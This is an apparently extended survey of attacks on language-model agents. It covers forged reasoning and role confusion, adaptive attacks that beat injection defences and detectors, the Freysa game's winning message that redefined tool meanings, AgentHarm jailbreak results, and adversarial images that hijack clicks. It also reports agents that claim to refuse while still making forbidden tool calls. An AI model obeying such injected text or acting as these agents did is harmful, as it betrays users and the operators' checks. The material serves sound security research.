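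David C explains that a language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and has no separate operation for carrying out an instruction. Even if a programmer enters text in two separate fields, the model receives it as one sequence. A quotation mark in that sequence is another token, which may make the model less likely to follow the text after it but cannot prevent the model from doing so.

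This argument applies to current models and doesn't rule out a different kind of model. Researchers are trying to attach a token's source to the numbers that represent it inside the model, so that the model gets this information separately from the text. David C says only that there is a good chance no one will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy and assuming that an attacker who hijacks it can do whatever its tools allow.

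### Role confusion

The chat template puts markers around each message, which give the model some information about who wrote it. An attacker who controls only a web page usually cannot produce genuine markers. Ye and colleagues tested whether models rely on these markers or on something an attacker can fake.

They first built an instrument, which they call a role probe. They took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answers to the user, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the numbers that the model computes internally for each token. Because the passages were the same in every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. If hₜ stands for the internal numbers at token t, the probe gives

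P(reasoning | hₜ),

the probability that the model represents the token as part of its own reasoning. There are equivalent scores for the other roles.

The researchers then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The pattern held for other roles in four models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters. Text written in the style of a user but wrapped in the markers for tool output, as in a typical web page injection, scored between 76% and 88% as user text.

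If style matters more than markers, forged reasoning should work well as an attack. Ye and colleagues had a second model write fake reasoning in the target model's style that concluded a harmful request was acceptable, then added it to the request. Across six models that almost always refused the plain requests, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. An absurd forged rule, which permitted drug synthesis if the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as a plausible one.

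The researchers then had a model reword the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rewording might weaken an argument in other ways, but the forgeries' reasoning score on the probe also fell, from 79% to 29%. Before the rewording, they had scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which scored 68%.

The drop from 61% to 10% applies only to forged reasoning. To test ordinary injections in web pages, Ye and colleagues surrounded the same command, to upload a secret file, with 212 different wordings. Some stated that the next passage came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest.

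Ye and colleagues conclude that models identify who is speaking largely from cues that anyone can imitate, and that models which resist injections do so by recognising familiar attacks. The first claim has good support, but the second rests mainly on one comparison. When an agent summarised a web page, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, while forged reasoning succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. One would expect this gap if the models had learned only a few patterns. However, the researchers could not probe OpenAI's closed models, whose internals are private, so the direct evidence comes from mid-sized open models.

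Contestants in the large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* independently found the same weakness. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, though most of the models had their own reasoning switched off.

### Causing an action and having permission for it

Even with better perception of roles, an agent would still have to decide what to do with each piece of outside text, because a useful agent has to act on some of it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes text that supplies information for the user's task from text that would add an action the user never requested. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent needs the file's identifier from a search result for its next call, but an instruction in the same result to send a copy to an outside address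 would add an unrequested action.

Both pieces of text influence what the agent does next. Write c for a proposed tool call, O for a tool's output and U for the user's request. Then

Induced(c, O) does not imply Permitted(c, U).

An attack succeeds, on this account, when a call that O induced takes effect without permission from U.

The same work tests SARA, a system that checks calls before they reach the tools. A separate model reads each tool output in isolation and judges whether that text alone would prompt a specific action. An email address in a signature counts as data, but the same address in a request to forward a report counts as a proposed recipient, and SARA records it as such. If the address later appears in an innocent lookup, that doesn't make it a permitted recipient. Checking individual arguments matters because an attack can leave the task intact and change only who receives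 the result. When the researchers removed SARA's ability to reject a call over a single argument, attack success in AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 2.49%.

Without a defence, the rate in that setting was 15.79%. SARA also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 72% to 67%, and nearly doubled the amount of text the models had to read. The attacks used four fixed wordings, so these results are weak evidence of how SARA would perform against an attacker who had studied it first.

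The distinction also misses attacks that work purely through false data. A tampered invoice need not contain any instructions, because the user has already told the agent to pay the amount on it. SARA excludes these attacks, along with cases where a user tells the agent to do whatever a document says.

### The test suites

Most of this testing began with two suites from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent tests indirect injection against agents with realistic tools and groups its cases by type of harm. AgentDojo also lets researchers measure how much useful work a defence prevents.

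How much useful work is lost to a defence depends heavily on the tasks. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also uses AgentDyn, a newer suite of shopping, software and household tasks in which the right next step often depends on what a tool returns. One defence, which restricts the agent to a limited set of tools, lowered the completion of ordinary tasks from 72% to 67% on AgentDojo, but from 65% to 44% on AgentDyn. A defence can therefore appear to reduce useful work only slightly on AgentDojo because the tasks there are predictable.

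Neither of the 2024 suites tests coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen, and neither requires an attack to stay hidden from the user. The larger problem is that developers often tested their defences only against attack texts that others had published.

### Training and detection under adaptive attack

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues designed attacks for eight defences and bypassed each one more than half the time. The October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues covered jailbreaks as well as injections. It tested 12 defences, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Its injection results show how each kind of defence fails.

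Most of the attacks repeat a loop in which a program proposes several injections, tries them on the defended agent, scores the results and produces new candidates from the best ones. In the version that Nasr and colleagues used most against agents, a language model rewrites the candidates. Another version also updates the attacking model's weights based on which injections work. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

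| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
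| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against AgentDojo's standard attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had held success to as little as 1%, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

Prompt Sandwiching fails because it reminds the model of the user's task, and an attacker can present the malicious action as a step in that task. One successful injection described a fake access check as a routine step that the agent had to complete before continuing. Reminding the model to finish its work does not make it less likely to perform that check.

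Training fails as a defence because the model learns to resist the attacks it has seen and the attacker writes different ones, as Ye and colleagues' results would predict. StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried, often against text that imitated the developer's own instructions.

Detectors have trouble with injections that read like office correspondence. One that went undetected cited a supposed new company policy that anyone who moved a meeting had to delete a particular temporary file. Nothing in that text alone marks it as an attack. Stricter detection also blocks legitimate work. In the tests of SARA, a detector reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 16% to 4%, but it also reduced the agent's completion of ordinary tasks from 72% to 44%. A detector that is itself a language model can also be manipulated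 by instructions addressed to it, as one of Willison's correspondents demonstrated within days of the term "prompt injection" being coined.

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, those calls must have come from the outside text. The method depends on attackers not knowing about this replacement, because an attacker who knows can write an injection that tells the model to behave normally when it is summarising.

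These tests favour the attacker in some ways. The search program received the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources the attacks required. Human contestants had less feedback, but on a subset of the tests they collectively succeeded every time, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time.

The gap between Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2 in BrowseSafe++ suggests that training still helps. In the public competition, too, a model's developer and training seemed to matter more than its general ability. Training makes attacks harder, and detectors stop careless ones, but neither guarantees that an agent will ignore hostile text.

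### What a success rate of 0.5% means

The competition ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conditions favored the attackers, who saw the whole conversation before the injection, knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, and could retry as often as they liked.

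The 0.5% figure understates how often the agent took the harmful action, because most scenarios also required its reply to hide the attack. The most robust models carried out the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. When Opus 4.5 did so, its reply met the scenario's conditions about a quarter of the time. The higher figures are more relevant to someone mainly concerned with whether the agent transfers money.

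If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A low success rate per email can still be a serious risk for an assistant that reads many hostile emails. If each one independently succeeds with probability p = 0.005, the chance that at least one of n = 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The chance passes 50% after about 140 emails.

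But the attempts were not independent, and p was not the same for all of them. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If, as an extreme case, the other 24 were impossible to break and attempts were spread evenly, the success rate in the 13 weak scenarios would be about 1.4%, and a thousand attempts on any one of them would almost certainly succeed. A thousand attempts on a scenario picked at random would succeed only about 35% of the time, because the attacker would usually have picked one that never breaks. More generally, if p varies between targets, putting the average into the formula overstates the risk to a typical target and understates the risk to a weak one, which attackers can choose to target.

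Once an attack has succeeded, an attacker who reuses it has a much higher chance of success than 0.5%. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, accounted for 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models.

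In the BrowseSafe++ results, single-attempt success rates were a poor guide to how often persistent attackers succeeded, with errors in both directions. A fixed injection succeeded 0.5% of the time against GPT-5.5, which implies a 27% chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts, but attackers who revised their text reached 65%. Against Sonnet 5, the fixed injection succeeded 2.1% of the time, which implies a 74% chance over 64 attempts, but attackers who revised their text reached only 31%.

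Unlike contestants, real attackers have to worry that their failed attempts may leave traces. David C suggests that operators log failed tool calls, since an attacker who is still refining an injection will probably cause some.

### Injections on the public web

How often an agent encounters injections matters as much as how often they succeed. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Many matches were innocent, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them using rules that grouped similar cases.

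The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million and one host in 87,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. The added cases can't be used to estimate prevalence, because the researchers retrieved only material that matched their phrases.

Site operators wrote roughly 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from people who supplied content such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% came from comments and other posts by users. Many of the injections were nuisances aimed at automated visitors. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, and others were instructions to write a story or stop with an error. Some injections were meant to keep AI systems away from a site's content or to detect them. About 1,500 were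 meant to improve somebody's reputation, and one host had 540 pages with instructions for models to treat it as the authoritative source on a topic and trust no other.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised web pages containing them. When the models received a page as plain text, the injections worked up to 8% of the time, and the smaller models did worst. When the page kept its structure, they worked between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time. So the form in which an application passes on a page matters, even if markup cannot enforce a boundary.

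The prevalence figures are probably too low, perhaps by a lot, because searching for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task outright, but their search list included phrases of that kind. It would probably not have matched the fake company policy that got past a detector in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Common Crawl also contains no private email or shared documents, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to put an injection.

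## Jailbreaks of models that can act

A jailbreak gets a model to break a rule that its developer trained it to follow or its operator gave it. The term "prompt injection" describes how the attacker's text reaches the model, so one attack can be both. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

If a web page tells an agent to forward the user's latest email to a stranger, the injected text has no refusal to overcome, because forwarding email is an ordinary task. Most developers train their models to refuse to send threats, whoever asks, so an injection that gets an agent to send one is also a jailbreak. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested worked both in chat and on web pages.

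Developers also train models to ignore instructions in tool output, so in a loose sense every successful injection breaks a trained rule, as a jailbreak does. "Jailbreak" and "injection" stay distinct only if "rule" covers what the model may do and not whom it should obey.

People can also disagree about which rule a jailbreak broke. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report. She says that Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but complied when the testers asked it to "fix this code", and that they then turned the results into test scripts, partly by hand. If the rule was "do not look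 for security flaws", asking Fable to fix the code got around it. Moussouris took the rule to be "do not help attackers", and it's hard to see how the request broke that rule, because a programmer has to find a bug to fix it.

### Whose trust a jailbreak exploits

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot into explaining how to make a drug can do harm without anyone else trusting the model's output. The attacker is also the reader and knows how the text was produced, having asked for it, so a wrong recipe would mislead only the attacker. This jailbreak is therefore not an attack on output trust. The harm would vanish if the reader refused to act on the text, but that test for an attack on trust only makes sense when the reader is someone other than the attacker.

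Some jailbreaks do harm as soon as the model writes the text, without anyone having to believe or execute it. In August 2026 Willison described research on the encrypted reasoning that AI companies send to customers' software. The researchers took encrypted reasoning from a strong model, passed it to a weaker model from the same company, and jailbroke the weaker model into writing it out. This revealed reasoning the companies had kept secret. The companies have apparently since fixed the vulnerability.

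A jailbreak becomes an attack on output trust when the recipient of a model's output treats the model's compliance as permission to act. Suppose a shop instructs its model to refuse refunds after 30 days and gives it a refund tool that pays out on every call. The shop assumes the model will refuse late refunds, so it treats every call as legitimate. A customer who jailbreaks the model can then get a late refund. If the payment software checked the purchase date itself, the same jailbreak would produce only a failed call and perhaps an embarrassing message.

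### The Freysa game

On 22 November 2024 the makers of the game Freysa put a language model in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency. Anyone could pay to send the model a message. It had two tools, `approveTransfer` and `rejectTransfer`. Calling `approveTransfer` sent the whole pot to the player and ended the game. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) quotes the warning in the model's instructions that it would "fail regardless of anything that is said" if it sent the money.

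The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. Willison (2024) reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 players had sent 482 messages by the end, when a message cost $444.36. He puts the prize at around $45,000, and The Block puts it at $47,316.05. The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting* gives an average price of $418.93 per message, which must be wrong, since 70% of those fees would have put about $141,000 in the pot. The pricing rule implies that players spent roughly $53,000 in total.

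Some players posed as security auditors, and one argued that paying out would build trust between humans and machines. The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, sent a message that imitated the start of a new session with administrator access and told the model to output only a tool call, without refusals or explanations. The message accepted the rule, repeating that the model had to protect the treasury, but claimed that `approveTransfer` was for money coming in and `rejectTransfer` for money going out. Then it offered a donation of $100. The model called `approveTransfer`, and the application sent the winner 13.19 ether.

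The attack worked by giving the model a false account of what its tool did. The application received only the tool's name and ran the call without checking whether a donation had arrived.

Only one of the 482 attempts against the model guarding the pot succeeded, an attack success rate of 0.2%. That is lower than the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the large public competition on prompt injection, but the one success was enough to empty the pot.

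### Three labels for the winning message

Willison wrote of Freysa, "Effectively this was a prompt injection challenge". He is right by his definitions, because the application combined its instructions with text from strangers. The rule against paying out the pot was in those instructions. Presumably no developer had trained the model to protect that pot, so the winner had no built-in safety measure to defeat.

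"Jailbreak" fits too, if the term covers an operator's rules as well as a developer's, because the model sent the money despite instructions forbidding it. Nasr and colleagues, who call it prompt injection when an attacker defeats the user's intentions, would also have trouble with Willison's label, because the attacker here was the user. A rule has failed if anyone can get round it by redescribing a tool, so it seems too generous to say that the model didn't break its rule because a call that accepts a donation is consistent with protecting the treasury.

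The third candidate is "badly designed access control", meaning a poor mechanism for deciding who may do what. No other program checked the model's decision on whether to release the money. This design was weak and would be negligent for a bank, but it wasn't bad for a game. Freysa's makers published the code and the instructions, and they chose the design on purpose, because players could not have won the money if a program had blocked every outgoing payment.

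The labels are compatible, but they suggest different fixes. "Prompt injection" suggests separating the player's text from the instructions, which no one knows how to do reliably. "Jailbreak" suggests making the model more robust, which would make the attack harder. Only the third label suggests a check that would work even after a player had fooled the model.

Models differ widely in how much they add to the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes tests of four leading models' safeguards against high-risk misuse. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The tests didn't involve guarding money, so the prices may not carry over, but an operator considering a model as a guard should still ask how much it would cost to break. In Freysa's case, the last message cost less than a hundredth of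 the money it won.

### AgentHarm and the move from chat to tools

A business that relies on a model's refusals needs them to work when the model has tools, but developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in chat. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether refusals carry over from chat to tool use. The researchers wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and varied them to get 440. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. The tools are simulated and have no outside effect. The researchers score the results mostly with fixed checks, such as whether the agent emailed the right address, so an agent gets a high harm score only if it completes the task.

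Without any jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the harmful tasks, GPT-4o 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85%. The researchers then slightly adapted a jailbreak template written for chatbots, for instance by mentioning tool calls. With this template, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell to 14% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 17%. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied, it scored 82%, the same as on harmless versions of the tasks, so the jailbreak hadn't made it less competent. Claude 3 Haiku, however, refused slightly more often with the template than without it.

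To compare chatbots with agents, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of the tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer in text. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50% of the agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%, but with the jailbreak these rates fell to 72.7% and 29.5%. The chat requests were similar to the agent tasks but not identical, and the agents' standing instructions to call all necessary tools and ask no follow-up questions may have discouraged refusals. Adding a short instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 49% to 83%.

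An application's settings can also make a model easier to jailbreak. Some providers let developers force a model to call a tool, and this setting alone cut Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate from 84% to 63%.

Most AgentHarm tasks are not attacks on output trust, because the malicious user is authorized to use the email account and the email program correctly does what that user wants. The model's refusals protect outsiders, but the results still matter to the shop because its refund rule also depends on the model refusing to call a tool.

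### Refusals with tools in 2026

The gap between refusals in chat and refusals with tools hasn't closed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful chat requests and 0.30 on AgentHarm. About five months earlier, the *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) reported 0.07 and 0.14 for the version that reasons before answering. Refusals apparently improved in chat and got worse with tools, but the earlier card calls its measure an "answer rate", so xAI may have changed the method. The chat requests also differ from AgentHarm's.

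Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used matched requests to get round that second problem. They posed each harmful request as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls, such as one that leaves a required approval blank. If R is the set of requests that a model refused in chat, their measure is

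D = (requests in R that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests in R).

A model therefore can't get a low D just by refusing often in chat. The table gives percentages for runs without the jailbreak-style pressure. The last column covers only runs with a safety reminder in the system message.

| Model | Refused in chat | D | D with safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 39 |
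| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 23 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 4 |

Command R's figure is low mostly because it seldom uses tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every such call was unsafe. Jailbreak-style pressure raised D to 66% for Qwen but had little or no effect on most of the others, so most of the failures came from simply giving the models tools. None of these models is close to the current frontier.

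Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had linked refusal to a direction in the numbers that a model computes, and researchers can score how strongly a request activates that direction. Adding tools lowered the score in four of the five models, and low scores predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the score to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then called no tool at all.

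*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that handle images, including proprietary ones, refuse less reliably when they use tools. It suggests this is partly because the original request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up. Repeating the request before the final reply restored some refusals.

### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also make a forbidden tool call and then refuse the request in its reply. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools for settings such as finance and education, and compared each final reply with the calls before it. When instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its reply in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7% of the runs where it refused.

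Tests that look for refusals by keyword can be misleading, because a reply containing "I cannot" doesn't show that the agent did nothing. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) used this method on AgentHarm and reports refusal rates of 84.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 95.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and almost zero for some other models. Differences that large are probably real despite this weakness.

In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests with neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude called no tool at all in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The test is strict, since in most settings any call to a tool that returned sensitive data counted as forbidden.

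When Claude failed, it had usually identified the jailbreak in its written reasoning, in 222 of 254 cases by a rough automated count. In one run it recognised a request to play an "evil confidant" as manipulation, but then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' access controls would determine whether the user had permission. A separate program blocked those calls. An application like the shop's, where the payment software relies on the model to refuse, would have no such program.

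### Harm spread across several screens

A model may also fail to refuse because nothing it reads looks harmful by itself. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 600 office tasks and no attacker. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei. One page says that the session uses a hot tub at 40°C, and another says that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. The agent has to combine these facts before it confirms the booking.

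General-purpose models from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team carried out the harmful action in between 17.5% and 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the danger in one added sentence, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22%. Nearly all the agents had opened the page with the key information, and they flagged the danger when the researchers asked them about the same screens. Those that reasoned first often wrote down the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway. An attacker could presumably exploit this by dividing a harmful task among pages that each look harmless, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test that.

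Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did much better, taking harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs. This was partly because they did less work: in three of the five configurations, they finished only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol had its lowest rate, 0.2%, at high effort, where it ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful tasks. At low effort, it finished 84% of the harmless versions and still took harmful actions in only 3.6% of runs.

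## Adversarial examples against agents

Research on adversarial examples began with image classifiers, models that label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "bus". Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, trace the discovery to two works of 2013, one led by Battista Biggio and one by Christian Szegedy. Both showed that a small change to an input could make a model's prediction wrong. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy explained why such changes are easy to find and introduced the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to find them.

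### The fast gradient sign method

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value in each pixel. Call the list x, and let L be the loss, a measure of how far the classifier's answer is from the right one. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each number in x, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. The attacker computes

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L).

Every number moves by the same small amount ε, up if that raises the loss and down if it lowers it.

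A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. For some image the total is −0.6, so it correctly answers "no". The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the total. Together they raise the total by 1.0 to +0.4, so the classifier answers "yes".

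Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.03. In general, the attacker can move the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum grows with the number of inputs, and a screenshot has millions of inputs.

Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient is a reliable guide only close to the original image. Attackers therefore usually use projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming any change that exceeds ε. Several of the studies below set ε at about 16/255, or 6% of the range from black to full brightness, which researchers conventionally treat as imperceptible. Radanliev, Santos and Maple, in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, reran the one-step method on a standard classifier and found, as expected, that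 larger values of ε caused more mistakes.

### From a wrong label to a chosen tool call

An attacker who targets an agent usually wants a particular output y, such as the text of a tool call. If x is an image in the agent's context c, the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes

P(y | θ, c with x + δ)

as large as possible, with no entry of δ larger than ε. Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the weights θ while the inputs stay fixed. The attack adjusts the input while θ stays fixed. A model with different weights might not respond in the same way, because the attacker fitted δ to θ.

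The model writes one token at a time, so the attack has to make each token of the target output likely. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) adjusted their images until every token had a probability above 99%. For a 33-token program, this gives at least a 72% chance (0.99³³) of producing the whole program when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities.

Some agents output screen positions, which the model writes as digits. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, point out that on a scale of 0 to 1,000, changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click by 100 units, while changing the last digit by one moves it by a single unit. They therefore gave the higher digits more weight in their loss. They also had to avoid optimizing for the average digit, because the average can match the attacker's target even when the model writes a different digit. If the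 attacker wants a 5, and the model gives 48% probability to 1, 16% to 8 and 36% to 9, the average is 5 but the model will write 1.

The attack moved the click into the attacker's chosen region in 45% of tasks on one open model, OS-Atlas, and 63% on another, UGround. The best earlier method did so in about 13% and 16%. In one example, a click meant for a quantity field landed on the checkout button. However, both models are small, and the attacker knew their weights and could alter the whole screenshot, whereas someone who uploads a picture to a website controls much less of it.

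### One picture on a web page

Wu and colleagues gave their attacker less control. They tested web agents on a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop, where the attacker was an ordinary seller or poster who could alter one picture that took up less than 5% of the page's pixels. They wrote 200 goals for the attacker, each with a program to check whether the agent had achieved it. Some goals required the agent to get a detail of an item wrong, such as its colour, and others required an action, such as adding the item to the cart. Every run began on the page with the altered picture, so the success rates apply only when an agent encounters that picture.

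Many web agents use a captioner, a smaller model that describes each picture in words for the main model. Captioners are often open models, so an attacker can download the weights and compute gradients. The researchers altered pictures to control their captions and achieved the attacker's goal in 67% of runs with GPT-4V as the main model and 31% with GPT-4o. The table compares this attack with others on GPT-4o.

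| Attack on the GPT-4o agent | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Instructions written into the item's text | 40 |
| Altered picture, with an open captioner | 31 |
| Altered picture, with GPT-4o writing the captions | 19 |
| Altered picture, with no captions | 10 |

In the last two rows, the attacker had no access to the weights of any model in the agent. The researchers optimized the picture to cause an error in CLIP, a family of open models that match pictures with text, and relied on it to cause the same error in GPT-4o.

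Written instructions worked best, so the attacker gave up some success for concealment. With the open captioner, 92% of captions contained the attacker's text. In effect, the altered picture caused the captioner to produce a prompt injection, which then failed against GPT-4o about two times in three.

Altered pictures also succeed less often when they are small or have text beside them. In a separate simulation, the success rate was 13% when the picture took up a sixteenth of the screenshot's width and text described the original item, compared with 55% when it took up half the width without such text. Agents that use phone apps may therefore be more exposed.

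Adding a second model to review the agent's work helped only when the attacker couldn't influence that model. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the reviewer received an honest caption, but rose to 36% when it received the attacker's caption. The misled reviewer approved more of the attacker's actions and sometimes sent good work back with harmful advice.

The harm a corrupted output does depends on how the rest of the system uses it. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) altered the camera images of simulated robots whose models predict the next few moments. One robot, which kept correcting itself from fresh images, still completed 96.6% of its tasks, down from 97.8%. Another relied on a planner that chose movements by their predicted results, and a much smaller alteration cut its success rate from 55% to 5%. The robots used different models, and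 the second result comes from one task with 20 runs per setting, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Malicious patches and moving targets

Aichberger and colleagues tried something harder, making an agent write one exact program. Their agents used Llama 3.2 Vision models, whose weights are public, and operated Windows from screenshots. The agent's software would execute whatever the model wrote in the right format. The attacker controlled a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a social media post. Of the two target programs, one filled up the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website.

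A patch fitted to one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair but never on a new screenshot. Patches fitted to 12 requests and 12 screenshots at once worked 75% to 100% of the time on new requests and screenshots. They worked less reliably when the researchers replaced the software that labels items on the screen (24% to 98%), or when the agent had to navigate on its own to an unfamiliar page containing the post (38% to 67%).

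Many web agents use software that numbers the items on a page, and the model replies with the number of the one to click. The numbers change as the page loads different items, so a picture that makes the model write "21" fails when the attacker's item is number 14. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) adjusted the picture using many rearranged versions of a page, targeting whatever number the attacker's item had in each. This made the model more likely to choose that item wherever it appeared, without changing the model itself.

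They counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the attacker's action. Across 2,250 tasks, four agent designs and six models, the average success rate was 91.9%. They also retested earlier attacks, including Wu and colleagues' image attack, and the best of these reached 17.4% by the same measure. An agent that had seemed fairly safe against the older attacks therefore seemed so mostly because those attacks broke when the page changed. The attacker still had a large advantage from studying the agent's code and the model's weights beforehand, but could control only the picture once the agent was running.

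### Why attacks transfer between models, and why they often fail

An attacker without the target model's weights can either query the model repeatedly with slightly different inputs, using its answers to work out which changes help, or fit the input to a similar model whose weights are available and hope that it also works on the target. Some query methods need the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final answers.

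Attacks can transfer between models because those trained on similar pictures and captions represent pictures in similar ways. A change that moves a photograph of a panda towards "dog" in one model may do so in another. But an attack that depends on one model's quirks will fail on others. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal representations and found similarities across several late stages of processing. Earlier attacks had mostly used only the last stage. To build their attack, they used several stages in three CLIP models, randomly switched off parts of those models during fitting, and penalised changes that worked well in some conditions and badly in others.

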